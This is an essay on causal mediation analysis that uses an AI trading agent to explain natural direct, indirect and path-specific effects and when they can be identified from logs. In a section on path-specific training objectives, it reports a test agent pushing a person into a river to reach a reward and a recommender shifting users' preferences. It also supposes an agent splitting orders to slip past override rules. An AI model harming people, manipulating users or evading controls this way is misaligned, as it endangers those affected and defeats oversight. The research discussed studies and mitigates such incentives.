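# Measuring an AI agent's causal contribution to outcomes as a path-specific effect

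## The question and the causal models it needs

Mediation analysis is the part of causal inference that estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and how much reaches the outcome by other routes. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, illustrate it with a trial in which researchers invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and gave 552 others a booklet of tips. The researchers wanted to know whether the workshops eased depression and how much of any relief came from the mediator, re-employment.

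A mediator can also be a decision. An agent, such as a person or a piece of software, observes an event and acts on it, and the action affects the outcome. The part of the event's effect that runs through the agent's action is a path-specific effect. A path-specific effect is the effect of a cause on an outcome through a chosen set of paths, with the other paths kept as if the cause had not changed.

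### A price shock and a trading agent

Suppose an investment fund lets an AI agent trade its portfolio, and one morning prices drop sharply. This shock, E, affects the portfolio directly by making the holdings worth less. It also affects the portfolio through the agent's response, A, because the agent sees the drop and may sell. The outcome, Y, is a large loss by the close of trading. Selling can deepen a loss by locking in a low price just before a recovery or by pushing the price down further, but it can also limit the loss if prices keep falling. On this day the agent sells and the loss is large, and the fund wants to know how much of the shock's effect on Y was due to the agent's response.

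Central bankers have begun to worry about this route. Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, has warned that autonomous trading agents could amplify volatility if they react in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said much the same and also warned of a threat to liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Amplification is a form of mediation, because the shock starts elsewhere and the agents' responses make its effect larger.

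### The equations behind the trading day

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term. The fund's day needs three:

- E = f_E(U_E)
- A = f_A(E, U_A)
- Y = f_Y(E, A, U_Y)

E is 1 if the shock comes and 0 if it does not. A is 1 if the agent sells and 0 if it holds. Y is 1 if the loss is large. The function f_A is the agent's policy, which turns what the agent observes into an action.

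The U terms are noise, meaning unobserved factors that determine a variable's value together with its direct causes. U_Y might include the number of buyers in the market that afternoon. U_A includes whatever else influenced the agent, including chance. Chance matters a good deal for an agent built on a language model, because the model can produce different outputs from the same input. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) represents a language-model agent's run as a structural causal model. It treats each action as a random draw given the exact state the agent decides from: its instructions, tool descriptions and full message history.

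Once the noise terms have values, the equations determine every other variable. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) note in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that the noise often stands for the individual under study, such as a patient or a customer. Here, one setting of the three noise terms represents one trading day, so holding the noise constant means asking about the same day.

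The causal graph represents these equations, with an arrow into each variable from each of its direct causes: E → A, E → Y and A → Y. Missing arrows are assumptions too. Leaving out an arrow from A to E assumes that the agent does not cause the shock, which would be false for a fund so large that its own sales start the fall. Many authors also assume that the noise terms are independent of one another. A rumour that makes the agent more likely to sell and also scares off other buyers would violate that assumption, because it would be part of both U_A and U_Y.

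### Observing, intervening, and asking about this very day

Suppose the fund finds in its records that large losses are more common on days when the agent sold. This observation is weak evidence about what selling does, because the agent sells when shocks come, and shocks cause losses by themselves.

The intervention do(A = 0), which makes the agent hold, replaces the equation for A with A = 0 and keeps the other equations. That the other equations would really stay the same is a substantive assumption, which Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) call autonomy in *Causal Inference*. When the action is set this way, selling days and holding days no longer differ in how often shocks arrive, so the sale causes any remaining difference in losses.

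In a counterfactual question, we take what actually happened as given (shock, sale, large loss) and ask what would have happened that same day if one thing had been different.

The answers at these three levels can differ widely, as a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows. Doctors tend to give a drug to patients who have a certain symptom, and in this invented population only people with a natural resistance to the disease have that symptom. Among patients who took the drug, 74 percent survived, compared with 32 percent of those who did not. But survival would be 25 percent if everyone had to take the drug and 40 percent if nobody could. The drug helps the resistant quarter of the population and harms the rest, and it looks beneficial in the raw comparison only because the resistant quarter gets most of the prescriptions. Of the patients who went without the drug and died,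 about 2 percent would have lived had they taken it. No experiment can measure that last figure directly, because patients who have died untreated can't then be given the drug.

Even a perfect experiment that measures average effects may not show what caused a single outcome. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which a player wins $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, calls heads and loses. Heads is as good a call as tails on average, so the average effect of the choice is zero, but calling tails on this flip would have won the player $10,000. Similarly, an agent's decision to sell could appear harmless on average over a year of trading and still have caused the loss on a particular day.

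Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in an introduction to causal models of agents, set out three steps for working out a counterfactual. The first, abduction, uses the record to narrow down the possible values of the noise. Suppose the market that day was either thin, so that the shock would cause a large loss whether or not the agent sold, or deep, so that it would not cause one in either case, or in between, so that it would cause one only if the agent sold. The recorded loss rules out the deep market. The second step, intervention, changes the agent's action in the model, for example with do(A = 0), which means the agent does not sell. The third, prediction, runs the equations forward again with the narrowed-down noise. The loss still occurs if the market was thin, but not if it was in between. The probability that the sale mattered therefore depends on how probable each of these two conditions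 is given the record, and the record of that day looks the same under both.

Unlike dice and drugs, an agent can adapt its policy to an intervention. Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions that allow this from those made after the policy is settled. If the fund secretly overrides one sale, f_A does not change. If the fund announces that it will override every sale above a certain size, and then retrains or re-instructs the agent, f_A may change, because the agent might learn to split its orders. The trading example concerns one day and a fixed policy.

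### The total effect of the shock

Write Y(1) for the value Y would take if an intervention set E to 1 and everything after the shock, the agent included, reacted as it normally does. Y(0) is the same with E set to 0. The total effect of the shock is then

P(Y(1) = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1),

that is, how much more probable a large loss becomes when the shock comes.

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) defines a version for the single day, called the total counterfactual effect. For the fund, this is P(Y(0) = 1 | record) − P(Y = 1 | record). The second term is 1 because the loss did happen. A result of −1 means the loss would certainly not have happened without the shock, and 0 means it would have happened anyway.

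Neither quantity distinguishes the routes by which an effect occurs. A fund whose agent never reacts to prices can show the same total effect as one whose agent did all the damage by overreacting to them. Triantafyllou and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hospital case in which an AI system suggests a treatment for a patient with sepsis, a clinician may override it, and the patient does badly. The total counterfactual effect of switching to another suggestion may be large even if the second treatment is no better for the patient than the first, because the new suggestion might have led the clinician to override it.

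### Why removing the agent does not answer the question

Removing the agent from the model and checking whether the loss remains seems like a shorter method, but it requires choosing a replacement, because the equation for Y needs some value of A. If the replacement holds instead of selling, the loss may vanish. If the fund would otherwise have employed a human trader with orders to sell after any sharp fall, the replacement sells too, and the agent appears to have made no difference.

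Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, discuss the same problem using an example of theft. Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs a moment before Eve would have done it. Without Alice, Bob loses the clubs anyway, so by this comparison the robbery did him no harm. They solve this by holding Eve to what she actually did, which was nothing, and then removing Alice's act. Bob now keeps his clubs, so the robbery counts as harming him.

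Doing nothing is not a neutral replacement either. In another case from Richens and colleagues, Alice does not give Bob a set of clubs. If she is a friend, the natural default is that she gives him none, so she has not harmed him. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, so failing to do so harms him. Richens and colleagues conclude that no single default suits every situation, so they treat the default as part of the question and state it alongside the causal model. They offer no general method for choosing it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) also makes the verdict depend on a chosen default value and on whose preferences count.

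"No action" also has several meanings, which researchers found when they tried to penalise AI systems for unwanted side effects. *Low impact agency* (2023) distinguishes a world in which nobody ever turned the agent on from one in which it runs and outputs an empty string. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) adds a difference in timing, since the agent may do nothing from the start or act as it did up to the last step and do nothing only then. If the fund's agent had been idle since January, the shock would have hit a quite different portfolio, whereas if it had been idle for only one decision, the portfolio would be the same except that one sale would not have happened. The one-step comparison also has to allow for consequences that arrive late. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a vase that an agent has just put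 on a conveyor belt is still whole one step later, so the comparison has to run forward until the vase would reach the end of the belt and break.

Other methods replace the agent's actions with something other than inaction. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the behaviour of groups of agents, draws a sequence of replacement actions from a baseline policy, lets the other agents and the environment respond, and averages the outcome over many repetitions. One of the interventions in *Causal Agent Replay* draws the same decision again from the agent's unchanged policy, which measures how much the outcome depended on chance in that decision. It would show no effect for an agent that always sells, however costly the sale.

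Because there are so many candidate replacements, anyone who picks one after seeing the loss can very nearly pick the answer. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, addresses this problem in a scheme for insuring agents' actions one at a time. The contract specifies a safe default for each kind of action in advance, and the operator cannot change it once the price of the action is known. For example, the default for "execute trade" is "paper trade", a simulated order with no money behind it. The contract must also specify how the agent continues afterwards. Fixing these choices in advance is sensible for any of these comparisons, whether or not the action is insured.

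### Three questions about one loss

Stating the replacement makes the comparison well defined, but the fund may have wanted a different one, because "how much did the agent contribute?" can mean at least three things.

The question can be about what the agent's action changed. Both scenarios then include the shock and differ only in the action. The agent sells in one, and either holds or makes a paper trade in the other.

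The question can mean who is to blame for an outcome. The answer depends on facts outside the three equations, such as what the agent's operators could foresee and what they told it to do. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants about a user who ordered an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts. Participants' estimates of how likely the harm would have been without the user did not differ significantly from their estimates of how likely it would have been without the AI. But on a 100-point scale of blame, they gave the user 87 on average and the AI 47.

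The question can also mean how much of the shock's effect the agent passed on. Suppose the agent had a standing instruction to sell that afternoon whatever prices did. If holding instead would have prevented the loss, the sale changed the outcome. But the agent passed on none of the shock's effect, because it would have sold without the shock too. Everitt, Hammond and colleagues treat influence and response as separate causal concepts. Passing on a shock takes both, since the agent has to respond to the shock and its response has to influence the loss.

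To answer this last question, we replace the agent's actual response with the action that the same agent, with the same noise, would have taken without the shock. We don't need to choose between holding, paper trading and a human trader, but we still need to define "without the shock". Wang and colleagues cite obesity as a classic example of an ill-defined cause. A person can reach a lower weight through exercise or through illness, with very different results for the heart. Similarly, "no shock" could mean a flat market or an ordinary day's small decline, and an agent that sells at the first sign of a fall might treat those two days quite differently.

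## Defining the part of an effect that runs through the agent

To measure how much of the shock's effect the agent passed on, we write A(1) for the agent's action when the shock comes and A(0) for its action on the same day without the shock. Y(e, a) is the outcome when we set the shock to e and the action to a. Y(1, A(0)) is then the outcome if the shock hits the market but the agent acts as if it had not. This is a nested counterfactual, the value a variable would take under one intervention if one of its causes had the value it would have had under another.

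When the agent reacts to what happens, the outcome is Y(1, A(1)) with the shock and Y(0, A(0)) without it. These are the Y(1) and Y(0) of the total effect. Mediation analysis adds two mixed cases. In Y(1, A(0)), the market responds to the shock but the agent acts as it would have without it, and Y(0, A(1)) is the reverse.

### Setting the agent's action by hand

The controlled direct effect fixes the agent's action at some value a and then changes the shock:

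CDE(a) = P(Y(1, a) = 1) − P(Y(0, a) = 1).

This effect is how much the shock raises the probability of a large loss if the agent does a with or without the shock. The effect for holding can differ from the effect for selling. A fund considering a one-day ban on all sales would want the effect for holding.

There is no controlled indirect effect, because the direct route is a single arrow from E to Y with no variable on it that we could fix. Fixing A blocks only the route through the agent. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, Pearl (2013) recalls that the lack of a controlled version had made the idea of an indirect effect seem to have no practical meaning, a view he had taken in his own 2000 book.

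### Letting the agent act as it otherwise would

The way out, which James Robins and Sander Greenland found in 1992 and Pearl developed, is to stop choosing a value for the mediator. Each day gets whatever action the agent would have taken on that day. The natural direct effect is

NDE = P(Y(1, A(0)) = 1) − P(Y(0, A(0)) = 1).

The shock comes, but the agent acts as it would have without it, so any change in the outcome must have travelled by the direct route. The natural indirect effect reverses the roles:

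NIE = P(Y(0, A(1)) = 1) − P(Y(0, A(0)) = 1).

Now the shock stays away, and only the agent behaves as if it had come.

Pearl gives these odd-sounding scenarios a practical reading. A firm may want to know what a decision would achieve if it hid the decision from a competitor, which is a natural direct effect. It may also want to know what it would gain by bluffing the competitor into believing it had made the decision, which is a natural indirect effect. For the fund, the direct effect is what a crash would do if the agent's price feed kept showing an ordinary morning's prices. The indirect effect is what would happen on an ordinary morning if the feed showed a false crash. Both scenarios change what the agent reacts to without dictating its action.

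The natural and controlled direct effects can differ even for one person. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only for headaches caused by a drug. The drug works for this patient only in combination with aspirin. The drug's controlled direct effect is nonzero when aspirin is fixed at a normal dose, but its natural direct effect is zero, because the patient would take no aspirin without the drug, and the drug does nothing without aspirin.

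Robins and Greenland also saw that measuring a natural effect directly would require observing the same patient both with and without the treatment. According to Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, this difficulty led researchers to neglect natural effects for nine years, until he worked out conditions under which data can determine them.

### The trading day in numbers

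Suppose the agent sells on 10 percent of days without a shock and on 70 percent of days with one. The probability of a large loss depends on both the shock and the sale:

| | Agent holds | Agent sells |
|---|---|---|
| No shock | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Shock | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Suppose also that the noise terms are independent. We can then calculate the probability of a large loss in all four cases by weighting the numbers in each row. For example, if the shock hits the market but the agent acts as it would have without the shock, the probability is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44.

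| | Agent acts as without the shock | Agent acts as with the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Market without the shock | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Market with the shock | 0.44 | 0.68 |

Each effect is the difference between two of these cells. The total effect is 0.68 − 0.12 = 0.56. The natural direct effect is 0.44 − 0.12 = 0.32, and the natural indirect effect is 0.24 − 0.12 = 0.12. The direct and indirect effects sum to 0.44, which leaves 0.12 of the total effect unexplained.

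The missing 0.12 comes from the interaction between the shock and the sale. A sale raises the probability of a large loss by 0.2 on an ordinary day but by 0.4 on a day with a shock, perhaps because buyers are scarce. The shock raises the probability that the agent sells by 0.6. The natural indirect effect is calculated using the ordinary day's rate, which gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. This leaves out the additional 0.2 that a sale adds to the probability of a large loss on a day with a shock, which accounts for the other 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

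Statisticians call this remainder the mediated interaction. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives a counterfactual formula for it, which for the fund is Y(1, A(1)) − Y(0, A(1)) − Y(1, A(0)) + Y(0, A(0)), or 0.68 − 0.24 − 0.44 + 0.12 = 0.12. The formula is part of a four-way decomposition by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, which also splits the direct effect. With holding as the reference action, 0.30 of the fund's 0.32 direct effect is the controlled direct effect. The other 0.02 comes from days on which the agent would have sold anyway and its sale makes the shock worse. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) object to the habit of treating mediated interaction as a statistical nuisance and argue that it can be informative. It is informative for the fund because it measures how much more harm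 the agent's extra sales do because the market is falling.

### Why the agent's share depends on the order

To get from 0.12 to 0.68, we have to switch both the market and the agent to their shock settings, in either order. If we switch the agent first, the probability rises from 0.12 to 0.24, and switching the market then raises it to 0.68. The agent accounts for 0.12 of the 0.56 increase, or 21 percent. If we switch the market first, the probability rises to 0.44, and switching the agent adds the remaining 0.24, or 43 percent of the increase. The agent's share depends on the order because the interaction between the agent and the market is counted toward whichever we switch second.

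Pearl turned this into an exact decomposition. It uses the reverse transition, in which the shock is present at the start and we take it away:

TE = NDE(0 → 1) − NIE(1 → 0).

The reverse indirect effect starts from a day with the shock and removes the shock only from what the agent reacts to. This lowers the probability of a large loss from 0.68 to 0.44, an effect of −0.24. Subtracting it from the direct effect of 0.32 gives the total effect, 0.32 − (−0.24) = 0.56. The direct and indirect effects can also swap roles, so that TE = NIE(0 → 1) − NDE(1 → 0) = 0.12 − (−0.44) = 0.56. In a linear model without interaction, reversing a transition only flips the sign of its effect, so both formulas reduce to the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

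*Path-Specific Effects* (Weinberger, 2019) calls the two figures for the agent the sufficient and the necessary indirect effect. The sufficient effect, 0.12, is what the agent's reaction would do without the direct route. The necessary effect, 0.24, is how much smaller the total would be if the agent had not reacted. A fund worried about false alarms in its price feed needs the sufficient effect. If it wants to know how much the agent's reaction added to the danger on days when the shock did come, it needs the necessary effect.

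The answers can differ widely, as an invented example from Pearl shows. A training programme raises the share of students who pass an exam from 24 to 70 percent, partly by getting them to do more homework. If the programme did not increase homework, its effect would shrink by 14 of those 46 percentage points, or 30 percent. But getting students to do the extra homework without the programme would add only 3.5 points, less than 8 percent of the effect. Pearl describes the larger figure as the part of the effect owed to mediation and the smaller one as the part mediation explains. For a school that hoped to replace the programme with homework reminders, the larger figure would greatly overstate the benefit.

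Authors do not agree on the names, so a published "natural indirect effect" may be either quantity:

| Comparison | Value | Share of total | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(0, A(1)) against Y(0, A(0)) | 0.12 | 21% | Natural indirect (Pearl); pure indirect (Robins and Greenland); sufficient indirect (Weinberger) |
| Y(1, A(1)) against Y(1, A(0)) | 0.24 | 43% | Natural indirect (Steen and Vansteelandt); total indirect (Robins and Greenland); necessary indirect (Weinberger) |

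The usage in the lower row is convenient because the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total. Pearl objects that it compares unlike things, because the direct effect then describes the arrival of a shock and the indirect effect describes its removal with the sign changed. His usage seems better for a definition, but anyone who quotes a share under it needs to say how they treated the interaction. One way to divide the interaction is to average over the two orders, as Shapley values do.

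On a single day, the disagreement can be complete. Suppose a large market loss requires both a shock and a sale, and the agent sells only if the shock comes. The loss occurs with the shock and not without it, so the total effect is 1. But neither the shock nor the sale causes a loss alone, so the natural direct and indirect effects are both 0. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a medical example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack the disease together, though neither works alone.

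In a market where either the shock or a sale is enough to cause a large loss, the natural direct effect, the natural indirect effect and the total effect are all 1. Adding the direct and indirect effects would therefore count the same loss twice, as Weinberger points out. The necessary indirect effect is 0, since the loss would have happened even if the agent had held. The agent's share is therefore all of the effect or none of it, depending on the order of switching.

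### Shares above one and below zero

The share of an effect that runs through the agent can be below 0 or above 100 percent, because the route through the agent and the other routes can change the outcome in opposite directions.

Suppose the fund has hedged against a crash, so that the shock by itself lowers the probability of a large loss by 0.1 whatever the agent does. A sale raises the probability of a large loss by 0.5, and the shock again raises the probability of a sale by 0.6. The direct effect is −0.1, the indirect effect is 0.3, and the total is 0.2, so the agent's share is 150 percent. Changing the order of the decomposition would not change this share, because the shock and the sale do not interact.

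The agent's share can also be negative. Suppose the shock directly raises the probability of a large loss by 0.5, and a sale lowers it by 0.2 because prices usually keep falling. The indirect effect is 0.6 × (−0.2) = −0.12, the total effect is 0.38, and the agent's share is about −32 percent, which means the agent prevented some of the harm the shock would otherwise have done. If the direct and indirect effects cancel exactly, the total effect is zero and the share is undefined, even though both effects are nonzero.

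Such figures appear in published research. *Intrinsic functional connectivity brain networks mediate effect of age on sociability* reports that one brain network mediated 119 percent of the effect of age on sociability. The proportion exceeds 100 percent because the indirect effect (−0.22) and the direct effect (0.03) had opposite signs. Its confidence interval ran from 12 to 428 percent, so the estimate is nearly useless as a share. In *The double-edged sword effect of AI technological disruption awareness*, a study of competence in design innovation, one psychological pathway accounts for 26.8 percent of the total effect and another for −25.5 percent. Anyone who saw only the combined indirect effect, about 1 percent of the total, could easily conclude that neither pathway mattered.

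The software package *manymome* calculates a proportion mediated only when all the effects have the same sign. Its documentation also warns that the proportion is unstable in small samples. The same-sign rule is sensible for reports on agents too. When the routes have opposite effects, the effects are still meaningful as changes in probability. A fund learns more from "the agent lowered the risk of a large loss by 0.12" than from "−32 percent".

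### Net effects, component effects and the contraceptive pill

An example that Hesslow published in 1976 led philosophers to consider causes that affect an outcome through opposing routes. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis through a chemical they produce in the blood, but they also prevent pregnancy, which is another cause of thrombosis. Do the pills cause thrombosis or prevent it? The leading theories of the time held that causes raise the probability of their effects. If the two routes cancelled out, the pills would not change the probability of thrombosis, and on such a theory it would be hard to say that they had any effect on it.

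Weinberger reconstructs the dispute that followed between Ellery Eells and Nancy Cartwright. Eells granted that the pills affect pregnancy and the blood chemical, and that each of these affects thrombosis. He denied that this gave the pills two different causal roles in any one population. Cartwright replied that one should sometimes hold pregnancy fixed, namely for women whose lack of pregnancy was not caused by the pill. Eells and Elliott Sober argued against holding such intermediate variables fixed, using the example of a phone call. You call me, the phone rings, and I pick it up. Your call caused me to answer, but once we hold the ringing fixed, it makes no difference to whether I answer, because I cannot see who is calling.

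In *A Tale of Two Effects*, Hitchcock (2001) agreed with other philosophers that "cause" has more than one meaning. He separated the pills' net effect, through all routes together, from their component effect along one route. The pills can prevent thrombosis on balance and still promote it through the blood chemical. This distinction fits the fund with the protective agent quite well, since the shock raises the risk on balance but lowers it through the agent.

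Weinberger thinks the distinction is right but incomplete. In some models Hitchcock's component effect is the same as a controlled direct effect, so there is one for each value at which the mediator could be fixed. Hitchcock gives no guidance on which of them matters and does not try to explain how the components relate to the net effect. Pearl does both with nested counterfactuals, which fix the mediator at the value it would have had before the change and leave the equations as they were. The mechanisms that produce the total effect therefore still govern the individual in the mixed case.

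However, Weinberger is wary of the word "decomposition" because no formula can fully separate the routes' contributions when they interact. The split given by the exact formulas above only reflects which route went first. He prefers to read a path-specific effect as how a path would transmit a particular change if the other paths did not transmit it, which makes every effect relative to a starting point. He leaves open whether treating one value as the default is merely convenient or reflects something deeper about causation. For the fund, the agent's 21 percent describes a change from whichever morning the fund has defined as having no shock.

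I would keep this reading because it resolves the apparent conflict between 0.12 and 0.24. The two numbers measure different changes, and both are correct.

### Choosing the arrows that carry the change

Weinberger's reading also extends to graphs with more routes. Suppose the agent reads news headlines, N, as well as prices. The shock then reaches the agent through both the price feed (E → A) and the headlines (E → N → A). The fund may want to know how much of the effect came through the headlines alone, because it could switch that source off. The natural indirect effect does not isolate that part, since it includes everything that passes through the agent.

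Pearl defines the path-specific effect for any such choice. We first select the arrows that make up the paths of interest, here E → N, N → A and A → Y. We then go through the equations one at a time. A selected arrow carries whatever value its starting variable now takes. Every other arrow carries the value that variable would have had under the reference cause, with the same noise. With "no shock" as the reference, the equations become:

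- N = f_N(E, U_N)
- A = f_A(0, N, U_A)
- Y = f_Y(0, A, U_Y)

The path-specific effect is the total effect of E in this altered model. Written out as a nested counterfactual, it is

P(Y(0, A(0, N(1))) = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1),

where A(0, N(1)) is what the agent does when prices look normal but the headlines report a crash. If the agent sells on 40 percent of such days, the probability of a large loss is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18. Without the shock it was 0.12, so the headline route carries 0.06, half of the natural indirect effect.

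The natural direct and indirect effects are both path-specific effects. Selecting only E → Y gives the natural direct effect, and selecting every arrow except E → Y gives the natural indirect effect. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, describe the unselected arrows as turned off, which is easy to misunderstand. An unselected arrow still carries a value, the one it would have carried without the cause. In the natural direct effect, for example, the agent keeps trading and still sells on 10 percent of days.

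In a medical example from Avin and colleagues, the blocked arrow is further downstream. The AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, for which patients take painkillers. To study how antibiotics and AZT combine, researchers could let AZT, pneumonia and painkillers affect survival as usual while the antibiotics affect it only as much as they would have without AZT. The difference between this effect and the total effect is what the change in antibiotics contributed. Neither the direct nor the indirect effect of AZT isolates that contribution, because the blocked arrow starts at the antibiotics and the drug's other side effects still influence survival.

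### Training an agent on a path-specific effect

The same definition can also serve as an agent's goal. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses the term "delicate" for parts of the world that are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as a user's political beliefs. A market price can also be delicate, since moving it deliberately may be illegal. The paper's method trains the agent to maximise only the effect of its actions on reward that does not pass through the delicate part. It scores each action as if that part had developed as it would under a default action, so the agent gains nothing by manipulating it. In a small test, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects a reward of 10, while the path-specific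 agent takes the long way round for a reward of 1. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the path-specific agent does use the short path. In a simulated recommendation system, the method slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed what users liked, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive therefore protects a delicate state only if the agent's unintended effects on it are harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability and consider hard to prove.

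## When the effect can be computed from data

The probabilities in the trading example were assumed to be known. A real fund would have only a log that records, for each day, whether the shock came, whether the agent sold and whether the loss was large. The log never shows the mixed case Y(1, A(0)) directly, because on a day with a shock nobody can record what the agent would have done without one. The mixed case is identifiable if the log and the causal assumptions together leave only one possible value for its probability. The conditions for identifiability are easiest to see when the agent makes a single decision and no intermediate variable lies on both routes.

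### Deriving the mediation formula

Let e be the state of the market and e* the state the agent reacts to. It takes four steps to express the nested counterfactual in terms of frequencies in the log.

1. P(Y(e, A(e*)) = 1) = Σ_a P(Y(e, a) = 1 and A(e*) = a). The sum runs over the possible actions. If the agent would choose a under e*, the nested outcome is the same as the outcome with the action set to a. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* lists this as a separate kind of consistency, because it links two hypothetical quantities to each other.
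2. = Σ_a P(Y(e, a) = 1) P(A(e*) = a). This step needs cross-world independence: what the agent would do under e* carries no information about what the outcome would be under e with the action set to a.
3. = Σ_a P(Y(e, a) = 1 | E = e, A = a) P(A(e*) = a | E = e*). This step assumes that the shock, the action and the outcome have no unmeasured common causes. It also needs positivity, meaning that the combinations of shock and action in the formula do occur.
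4. = Σ_a P(Y = 1 | E = e, A = a) P(A = a | E = e*). This step uses ordinary consistency: if the shock came and the agent sold, the recorded outcome is Y(1, 1).

The last line is Pearl's mediation formula. To find P(Y(1, A(0)) = 1), the fund averages the loss rates from days with a shock (0.4 after holding, 0.8 after selling), weighting them by how often the agent holds and sells on days without one (0.9 and 0.1). The result is again 0.44.

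If the fund has measured a common cause, such as the previous day's volatility, it can apply the formula separately at each level of volatility and average the results. Steen and Vansteelandt say that participants' depression before the job-search trial needs this adjustment, since it probably affected both re-employment and later depression. The method does not work if the shock itself affects the common cause, which is then called a recanting witness.

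Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson (2019) prove in *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* that consistency follows from the equations of a structural causal model. In practice, it can fail because of how the log divides the data into units. *Mediated probabilities of causation* points out that consistency rules out interference, in which one unit's treatment changes another unit's outcome. If the fund's units are days, a sale on Monday leaves fewer shares to lose value on Tuesday. The fund would then have to include Monday's closing portfolio among the measured variables.

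### An agent that almost always does the same thing

Positivity is a serious problem for software agents because their policies can be nearly deterministic. Suppose the log contains 200 days with a shock and the agent sold on 198 of them. The formula gives a weight of 0.9 to the loss rate on shock days when the agent held, and the log has only two such days. The estimate is 0.08 if neither day ended in a large loss, 0.53 if one did, and 0.98 if both did. If the agent sold on all 200 days, the log contains no information about that loss rate, and any figure the fund reports comes from its statistical model.

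However, not every combination has to occur. *Bayesian Mediation Analysis for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) requires only that the mediator's values with and without the treatment overlap enough to evaluate the mixed cases. Suppose the agent never sells on an ordinary day but sometimes holds during a shock. Computing Y(1, A(0)) then requires only the loss rate on shock days when the agent held, which the log contains. Computing Y(0, A(1)) requires the loss rate on ordinary days when the agent sold, but there are no such days. The fund can therefore compute the necessary indirect effect but not the sufficient one.

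It could also create the missing data by making the agent hold on a few randomly chosen shock days. This costs money if selling was the right response, but it also ensures that nothing about the market influences the choice of action on those days.

### A signal that is missing from the log

Suppose the agent receives a private signal, such as a broker's message that buyers are leaving the market. The signal is bad on half of all shock days. On those days the agent always sells, and the probability of a large loss is 0.96, which would be the same if it didn't sell. On the other shock days the agent sells 40 percent of the time, and the probability of a large loss is 0.4 whether or not it sells.

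In this market the agent's sales make no difference on shock days. But if the log omits the signal, the fund sees large losses on 80 percent of the shock days when the agent sold and 40 percent of those when it held, as in the original example. The mediation formula gives 0.44 for Y(1, A(0)), so the fund attributes 0.68 − 0.44 = 0.24 of the probability of a loss to the agent's reaction, although the true figure is zero. The effect cannot be identified from the log because two different markets produce the same log.

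Randomising the shock would not make the path-specific effect computable from data if the mediator and outcome have a hidden common cause. Steen and Vansteelandt show that such a cause drops out of the total effect when treatment is random, because the mediator and outcome are then always taken under the same treatment value. A path-specific effect combines the outcome under one treatment value with the mediator under another, and no average over the data removes the hidden cause from that combination.

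Recording the signal solves the problem, and an agent's operator is better placed to do this than a doctor. If the log contains the complete input to a language model, only the random draw that selects the model's output remains in U_A, and that draw is unrelated to the market. This is an inference from how such agents work, and it holds only if the logged input is complete. Stored memories, search results and changes to the instructions are easy to leave out. An omitted input causes the error above if it affects the agent's choice and also predicts the loss, but one that affects only the choice is harmless because it acts as more noise.

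### The assumption that no experiment can test

An experiment can check for ordinary hidden common causes. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2021) describes one that randomises both the cause and the mediator, then compares the results with data in which only the cause was randomised. For the fund, the experimenter would set the shock and the action independently in a simulated market. If the loss rate after a forced sale differs from the rate after a sale the agent chose, the action and the loss share a hidden cause.

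No such comparison exists for cross-world independence. An experimenter would have to run the same day both with and without the shock, an obstacle Robins and Greenland had already recognized. A patient who has gone through one treatment is seldom in the same state for the other, so Robins and colleagues make an exception only for the rare cases where a valid cross-over trial is possible. A simulator that can restart a day with the same noise would be such a case. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also notes that no physical experiment can ensure cross-world independence.

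The three-equation model of the trading day includes this assumption implicitly. A(0) depends on chance only through U_A, and Y(1, a) only through U_Y. If the two noise terms are independent, so are A(0) and Y(1, a), even though they belong to different worlds. Models with this property are called multiple-worlds models. James Robins introduced the alternative in 1986, a single-world model that assumes independence only among quantities that could occur together. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) still describes the cross-world assumptions as controversial and reviews ways to avoid them.

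Defenders of the stronger model have argued that realistic processes in which the single-world assumptions hold but the cross-world one fails are hard to think of. Robins and colleagues reply with two hypothetical studies of river blindness. In the first, researchers assign the drug ivermectin at random, and participants can visit a clinic that treats its side effects. In the second, patients choose whether to take the drug, and there is no clinic. The cause is which study a patient is in, the mediator is the drug, and the outcome is eyesight.

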